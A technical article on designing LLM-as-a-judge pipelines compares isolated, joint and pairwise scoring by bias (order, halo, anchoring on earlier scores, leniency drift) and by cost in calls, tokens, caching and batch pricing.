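The criteria stayed in their original order, so those near the beginning may also have differed in kind from those near the end. The rotations by Xu and colleagues are better evidence that position itself matters. But the comparison by Zhang and colleagues shows that using a single call can also make a judge more lenient overall, and reordering the criteria wouldn't necessarily fix that.

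Leniency makes it harder to choose between answers. In this experiment, an answer's reward was the weighted share of criteria it met, so a judge that marks nearly every criterion as met gives many answers the same reward. For science answers from Qwen3-1.7B, the share of tied pairs rose from 26.3% to 63.6% when the smaller judge assessed all the criteria together. With GPT-OSS-20B, the largest increase was seven percentage points.

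The effect on training was less clear. Models trained with one call per criterion had the higher average score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but many of the differences were small. In another test with a larger answering model, each method did better on two of four benchmarks.

Scoring several criteria in one call can also produce a halo effect, in which a general impression of the answer influences all its scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports this for essay grading, where scoring each dimension in a separate call halved the effect. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), GPT-4o judged pairs of responses and did worse on every measure when one call covered all the criteria, even with an instruction to treat each one separately. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion in its main tests to avoid possible halo effects.

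### A random score from an earlier round

Systems that revise an answer until a judge accepts it often keep a record of earlier scores. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (August 2026), Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues tested how such a record affects the next score. They used eight judges and 20 fixed answers, including summaries, code reviews, creative writing and replies to factual questions.

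The judges scored each answer from 0 to 5, and a score of at least 4 counted as acceptance. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the answer and the rubric. In another, it also described the answer as a revision and gave an attempt number and an earlier score. A program had drawn that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it contained no information about the answer's quality, but the judges weren't told this.

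| Judge | Change in average score | Change in acceptance rate, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

Seven of the eight judges gave detectably lower scores, although the drop was very small for two of them. The change for Llama-3.1-8B could be due to chance.

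The exact value of the earlier score didn't always matter. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 to 4.36, and it made almost no difference whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9. But on one summary, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27.

A judge could reasonably treat a low score from an earlier review as evidence that an answer is weak, so the experiment doesn't prove that the judges reacted irrationally to the score. It also can't separate the effect of the score from that of the attempt number, which appeared in the same record. But a judge that has seen the first score can't give an independent second opinion.

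Kapetanovic and colleagues found the same problem in a company's system for checking marketing messages. GPT-4.1 reviewed 222 messages that an earlier classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6% of them when it didn't see the wrong label and 11.3% when it did. On 219 other messages, showing it a wrong label lowered its accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%.

A warning to ignore the record prevented the loss of accuracy on those 219 messages, but the same warning didn't help in a test of numerical scores on one summary. In that test, the earlier score lowered the new one by 0.43 points without the warning and by 0.46 with it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning increased the drop to 0.63.

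It is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of the prompt. The program can store scores, labels and attempt numbers elsewhere and build each call from the question, one answer and the shared instructions. This matters especially when only some of the answers have been judged before. If a program compares a revised answer with a new one and shows the judge the revised answer's old score, only the revised answer is at risk of a lower score.

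### Isolated calls have no shared yardstick

Even without any earlier verdicts, two isolated scores may not mean quite the same thing. The judge has to decide in each call how good an answer must be to earn a 7. A simple way to write this is *sᵢ* = *qᵢ* + *cᵢ*, where *qᵢ* is the quality the judge perceives in answer *i* and *cᵢ* is its leniency in that call. The difference between two scores is then

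*s*₁ − *s*₂ = (*q*₁ − *q*₂) + (*c*₁ − *c*₂).

A judge may be more lenient in one call than in another, so scoring answers separately can change which one wins. Suppose two answers would score 7.0 and 6.8 under the same standard, but the judge is 0.5 points more lenient when it scores the second. The second answer then wins by 0.3 points. If the judge instead scores both answers in one prompt and applies the same standard to each, its leniency doesn't affect the difference between their scores.

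A judge's score for the same answer varies between calls. In tests from *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, each judge scored the same response ten times with random sampling on. Even the best judges gave a score other than their most common one about a quarter of the time.

Differences between judges can be much larger. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, two models that agreed equally well with human rankings of essays gave the same essays scores up to 219 points apart on a 1,000-point scale. An upgrade within one model family shifted scores by up to 13% of the scale. A program therefore shouldn't compare scores from different model versions. To detect such shifts, a developer can regularly rescore a fixed set of essays. Rescoring 20 essays revealed four of the five shifts in that study.

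If a judge is too strict or too generous by the same amount for every answer, the error doesn't affect which one is chosen. It matters when the score itself is used, such as when an answer has to reach a pass mark.

### Adding the same scored example to each call

A developer can give isolated calls shared context by including the same scored example in each one. *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested this on RewardBench 2, where each question has four candidate answers and only one is correct. GPT-5.4, with reasoning turned off, scored each answer alone from 1 to 10. The judge had to give the correct answer the highest score, and a tie for first counted as an error.

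For each question, a program picked another question at random, usually from the same category, and had GPT-5.4 score one of that question's answers. It then added the question, answer and score as an example to the prompts for all four candidates.

| Example in the prompt | Accuracy, one score per answer | Accuracy, average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A correct answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
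| An incorrect answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category | 72.4% | 81.7% |

With one score per answer, every kind of example raised accuracy, by 0.7 to 2.1 points. The baseline's margin of error is 2.1 points, so each gain on its own is weak evidence that examples help. An example from another category helped as much as a correct answer from the same category, which suggests that any benefit came from showing the judge how to use the scale rather than from information about the subject.

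The gains disappeared when the program averaged eight scores. Averaging alone added 9.8 points. Much of that improvement probably came from breaking ties, because the share of questions with a tie for first place fell from 20.4% to 4.5%. A one-sentence criterion for each category, such as checking that the mathematical reasoning is valid, helped more than an example. It raised accuracy to 74.7% with one score and 83.6% with eight.

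The example is part of the fixed instructions and is the same for all four candidates, so it doesn't make their order matter. Order would matter again if the program used the first candidate on the list, or the one it had just scored, as the example.

The choice of example can still shift all the scores. Li and colleagues began their study after they gave a judge for a financial adviser chatbot one example of a 4-point answer and saw the scores of unrelated answers change. They later tested reference answers to the same question as the answer being graded, each labelled with a score. When the label was between 1 and 4, several judges tended to give scores close to it. Reference answers labelled 5 gave the best agreement with human ratings and didn't pull the scores towards 5 in the same way.

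These reference answers showed the judge how to answer the question, which the examples in Lail and Markham's test couldn't do because they came from other questions. Both reference answers and examples become part of the standard the judge scores against, so a developer who replaces either partway through an evaluation has to rescore the earlier answers before comparing them with the new ones.

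## The cost in calls and tokens

Isolated scoring repeats the instructions and the question for each answer, while a joint prompt includes them once. The relative increase in tokens depends on how long this shared text is compared with the answers, and on how many times a developer would otherwise run the joint prompt to average out order effects.

### Counting input tokens

Models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and providers charge for each one. Suppose the instructions and question take *P* tokens and each of the *n* answers takes *L* tokens. The table's last column uses *P* = 800, *L* = 500 and *n* = 10.

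| Method | Calls | Input tokens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 1 | *P* + *nL* | 5,800 |
| Isolated scoring | *n* | *n*(*P* + *L*) | 13,000 |
| *m* shuffled joint prompts | *m* | *m*(*P* + *nL*) | 5,800*m* |
| All pairs in both orders | *n*(*n* − 1) | *n*(*n* − 1)(*P* + 2*L*) | 162,000 |

Isolated scoring uses more tokens than two shuffled joint prompts (11,600) but fewer than three (17,400). Even nine shuffled orders left more than half of the flips in the batches described earlier, so a developer who only wants to remove order effects will usually use fewer tokens by scoring answers in isolation. Extra shuffled rounds may still be worth the tokens when seeing several items together improves accuracy, as it did for search passages.

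As the number of answers grows, the number of tokens needed to judge them one at a time approaches 1 + *P*/*L* times the number needed for one joint prompt. With the same instructions, that limit is 2.6 for 500-token answers and 17 for 50-token answers, so the relative increase is much larger for short texts such as tweets.

For two answers, isolated scoring takes 2,600 tokens and a pairwise judge takes 3,600 for both orders. Isolated scoring always takes 2*L* fewer tokens than judging both orders, because the judge reads each answer once instead of twice. A pairwise judge that uses only one order takes 1,800 tokens.

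Judging all pairs of ten answers in both orders uses about twelve times as many tokens as isolated scoring. A knockout tournament needs only nine pairs to find a winner, and judging them in both orders takes 32,400 tokens, but one wrong verdict can eliminate the best answer.

Isolated scores can also be reused. If an eleventh answer arrives, the developer can score it using 1,300 tokens and compare the result with the ten stored scores. A new joint prompt with all eleven answers takes 6,300 tokens, and comparing the new answer with each of the other ten in both orders takes 36,000. The stored scores remain comparable only if the model and the instructions haven't changed.

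### Output tokens and waiting time

Output costs more per token than input. Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching* lists output at five times the input price for all the company's models. Google uses the same ratio for its Gemini 4 models and bills reasoning as output. At that ratio, 100 tokens of reasoning cost as much as reading a 500-token answer.

Batching doesn't necessarily reduce this cost. *PromptPack* (2026), which studies labelling for online recommendation, points out that a model still has to write a separate record for every item in a batch. If a judge writes 300 tokens about each of the ten answers, it produces 3,000 output tokens in either format, which cost as much as 15,000 input tokens. In total, isolated scoring then costs as much as 28,000 input tokens, 35% more than the 20,800 for one joint prompt. Two shuffled joint prompts cost 41,600, because the judge writes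 everything twice.

This calculation assumes the judge writes equally long assessments in both formats. A joint judge that returns only a ranking, or discusses the answers briefly as a group, will produce less output. Reasoning models may use more or fewer reasoning tokens on a long list than on the same answers judged one at a time, so developers should compare token counts from a trial run.

Isolated calls can run in parallel, so the wait can be as short as the slowest call. In a joint prompt, the model writes one verdict after another, so the wait grows with the number of answers. Shuffled joint prompts can also run in parallel. In the tests by Korikov and colleagues, scoring 30 passages in one prompt took one-thirtieth as many calls as scoring them separately, but both methods allowed parallel calls. Some listwise methods don't allow them, because they move a window through the list and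 each step depends on the result of the one before.

The number of calls that can run in parallel depends on the provider's rate limits or, for a local model, on the hardware. On local hardware, batching can save time overall. *Open-Weight LLMs Are Often Competitive with Commercial APIs* (2026) tested prompts with several political texts and found that batching reduced the median time per item for every local model, with speedups of 1.23 to 1.86 times.

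Some of these batches produced output that the program couldn't use. With ten items per prompt, Gemma 4 26B gave unusable responses for 72% of the items on one task. In a separate test of OpenAI models, GPT-5.5 gave unusable responses for 68% of the items on another task. Retrying these items reduces the savings. Very large batches can also make the output longer. In *Towards Cost-effective LLMs Routing with Batch Prompting* (2026), output costs per item stayed about the same until the batches became too large for the model, which then produced repetitive or malformed text.

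### Paying less for repeated instructions

Most of the extra input in isolated scoring is repeated text. With prefix caching, the provider stores the model's internal representation of a prompt's opening and reuses it when another prompt begins with exactly the same text. The stored representation contains nothing from the answers that follow, so reusing it doesn't make one answer's score depend on another.

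Suppose cached tokens cost a tenth of the normal price and the first call costs the usual amount. The ten isolated calls then cost the equivalent of

800 + 9 × 80 + 10 × 500 = 6,520 input tokens.

With caching, the ten calls cost half as much as without it and only 12% more than one joint prompt. If an earlier call has stored the instructions and question, the ten calls cost 5,800, the same as one uncached joint prompt.

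Caching also helps shuffled joint prompts, but less, because they share only the 800 tokens before the first answer. Everything after that point changes with the order. The table first adds caching, with cached tokens charged at a tenth of the normal price, and then adds the output from the earlier example, at 300 tokens for each answer in a call.

| Method | Input with caching | Input and output |
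|---|---|---|
| One joint prompt | 5,800 | 20,800 |
| Isolated scoring | 6,520 | 21,520 |
| Two shuffled joint prompts | 10,880 | 40,880 |
| Three shuffled joint prompts | 15,960 | 60,960 |
| All pairs in both orders | 97,920 | 367,920 |

When comparing all pairs, a developer can also cache the first answer, because each answer comes first in nine prompts. This reduces the input cost from 97,920 to 61,920, which is still more than nine times the cost of isolated scoring.

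### Current prices and minimum lengths

In practice, many providers charge extra to store a prefix, and they don't cache short ones. The next table shows late-2026 terms from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google; Google's cached price comes from its price list. Prices are multiples of the normal input price, and the last column applies them to the ten isolated calls.

| Model | Minimum prefix | Storing it | Reusing it | Ten isolated calls |
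|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 512 tokens | 1.25 | 0.025 | 6,180 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 512 tokens | 1.25 | 0.05 | 6,360 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 512 tokens | 1.25 | 0.1 | 6,720 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1,024 tokens | 1.25 | 0.05 | 6,741 with a longer prefix |
| GPT-5.6 | 1,024 tokens | 1.25 | 0.1 | 7,202 with a longer prefix |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 4,096 tokens | 1 | 0.1 | 13,000, no caching |

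The 800-token prefix in the example meets the minimum length for current Claude models but is too short for the other models in the table. For the two GPT models, the last column assumes that the developer adds 224 tokens to reach the minimum. OpenAI calculates that with ten requests, a reuse price of 0.1 and the standard storage charge, this padding saves money if the original prefix has at least 221 tokens. The added text should be useful, such as scored examples, but it may change the scores, so every candidate needs the same version.

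Gemini 4 models have a reuse price of 0.05. Google will start charging 1.25 times the input price for storage on two of them, Neon and Hydrogen, on January 12, 2027.

A developer can also lose the discount by setting up the calls incorrectly. The shared text has to come first, and the stored section has to end before the answer, or the next call won't match it. On GPT-5.6 and later models, OpenAI's default setting stores everything up to the end of the latest message. For ten isolated calls with different answers, the developer would then pay the storage price for all 13,000 tokens, the equivalent of 16,250 at the regular price. The developer can avoid this by explicitly marking the end of the shared text.

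Parallel calls can cause a similar problem. At Anthropic, a stored prefix becomes available only after the first response starts. If all ten calls start together, the developer pays to store the same instructions ten times, and the total rises to 15,000 tokens, more than without caching. To avoid this, the developer can send one call first and the other nine once its response begins. Anthropic and OpenAI also accept a request that stores the prefix without producing an answer.

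Requests can miss the cache even when the setup is correct. OpenAI warns that traffic above 15 requests per minute may go to machines that don't have the stored text. It gives the example of an LLM judge with a fixed rubric and one conversation per request, and reports that about 70% of input tokens came from the cache in one such deployment.

### The case for large batches

Pipal, Vogel and colleagues (2026) make the strongest case for batching in *Researchers waste 80% of LLM annotation costs*. They had eight commercial models classify 3,962 tweets about content moderation by relevance, topic and two other variables, in batches of 1 to 1,000. Batches of 100 cut costs by over 80% for six of the eight models, with a loss of less than two points of accuracy.

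With 250 or more tweets per prompt, the accuracy of GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano fell by 27 to 36 points, and many responses were unreadable. But Claude Haiku 4.5 never lost more than 1.1 points, even with 1,000 tweets.

Pipal and colleagues also asked for several variables in the same call. For 100,000 tweets and four variables, combining the variables and using batches of 25 cuts the number of calls from 400,000 to 4,000. They estimate that this lowers the cost with a mid-priced model from about $337 to less than $50.

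Savings are this large only when the texts are short and you pay full price for the repeated instructions. The table shows the input tokens per item with 800 tokens of instructions. Cached tokens cost a tenth of the full price, and the figures leave out the one-time cost of storing them.

| Method | 50-token texts | 500-token texts |
|---|---|---|
| One per call, no caching | 850 | 1,300 |
| One per call, with caching | 130 | 580 |
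| Batches of 25, no caching | 82 | 532 |
| Batches of 25, with caching | 53 | 503 |

Without caching, batching saves 90% on the short texts and 59% on the long ones. If both methods use caching, the savings fall to 59% and 13%. Pipal and colleagues don't consider caching. Their four-variable instructions have about 2,300 tokens, so for a 50-token tweet, caching alone would reduce the input cost of a separate call by 88%. But Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models they tested, couldn't cache instructions that short, because it requires at least 4,096 tokens.

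### Accuracy and stability are different measures

Xie and Alanwar measure how many decisions change when an item moves to another batch, and they recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. This doesn't necessarily contradict Pipal and colleagues, who measure how many labels are correct.

Two conditions can have similar accuracy and still label many tweets differently, because their errors can fall on different tweets. Pipal and colleagues ran each condition once, in a single shuffled order, so we can't tell from their experiment how many labels would change if the tweets were batched differently.

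They also argue that batching causes less error than the 6% to 21% disagreement between their human coders. But a two-point accuracy loss is a net figure, in which new errors and corrections cancel out, while the disagreement between coders counts every differing label. The share of labels that change between batches would be a better comparison. Xie and Alanwar measured that share mostly on open models, so their results may not apply to the commercial ones.

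The right measure depends on how people use the labels. A researcher who wants to know how common a topic is among 100,000 tweets can tolerate label changes that cancel out, although a batch that makes the model stricter could still bias the estimate. A platform that removes individual comments, or a teacher who grades students, has to justify each decision separately.

Xie and Alanwar also compare the costs of isolated and batched grading. If the instructions have *S* tokens, cached tokens cost a fraction *c* of the normal price and a batch has *k* items, isolated grading with caching costs (*c* − 1/*k*)*S* more per item than batches without caching, measured in normal-price tokens. With batches of 25, isolated grading is cheaper when *c* is below 0.04, as it is for Claude Fable 5.2 (0.025). When *c* is 0.1 and the instructions have 800 tokens, isolated grading costs 48 tokens more per item,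 or 77 more if the batches also use caching.

On a developer's own server, reusing a prefix of any length takes almost no computation. By this calculation, isolated grading there takes about as much computation as batching with caching and less than batching without it. The calculation counts only input tokens, so batches may still finish sooner. Xie and Alanwar accept batching when the instructions are short and the items are clear, as with star ratings, but advise developers to measure its effect first.

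### What providers recommend

Providers' advice varies with the task. Anthropic's guide to content moderation recommends batching when decisions needn't be immediate, as Xie and Alanwar note. Anthropic also estimates the cost for a platform with a billion posts per month, based on its batched prompt. Each post has about 29 tokens, so sending 800 tokens of instructions with every post would multiply the input by almost 30. OpenAI's example of an LLM judge, by contrast, puts one conversation in each request and relies on caching to reduce the cost.

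A provider's "batch API" processes requests later in exchange for a discount, but each request keeps its own prompt. Anthropic's *Batch processing* lists a 50% discount and suggests the service for large evaluations. Google offers the same discount. At half price, the ten isolated calls cost the equivalent of 6,500 input tokens even without prefix caching, and the scores remain independent. Joint prompts qualify for the discount too, so it doesn't change which method is cheaper. Batch APIs don't suit a system that needs the verdict immediately, such as a chatbot choosing which reply to show.

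### Hiding the answers from one another

A developer who controls the model's software can put several answers in one prompt and still judge each one independently by changing the attention mask. With the usual causal mask, the tokens of the third answer can attend to the first two answers. A block mask restricts them to the shared instructions and the third answer.

Even if a mask hides the answers from one another while the model processes them, a verdict can still depend on the other answers if the model then writes all the verdicts in the usual way. Xie and Alanwar point out that in several earlier methods with such masks, the text generated after the items could still use all of them.

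For full independence, three conditions have to hold:

- Each answer's tokens use only the shared instructions and that answer.
- Each verdict uses only the shared instructions, its own answer and any text the model has already written about that answer.
- The answer's label and the position numbers of its tokens don't depend on its place in the list.

The third condition matters because a model also reacts to labels and positions. In the example, the instructions take positions 1 to 800. The first answer would normally take positions 801 to 1,300 and the second 1,301 to 1,800. So that order doesn't matter, the software gives both answers positions 801 to 1,300 and the same label, and starts both verdicts at position 1,301. It records separately from the prompt which verdict belongs to which answer.

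Under these conditions, the model performs the same calculation for each answer as it would in a separate call, apart from small numerical differences. It processes the instructions once and can generate the verdicts in parallel. As with isolated scoring, it loses any benefit from comparing the answers. On a server that already reuses prefixes, separate calls provide the same independence with a similar amount of input processing and no special mask.
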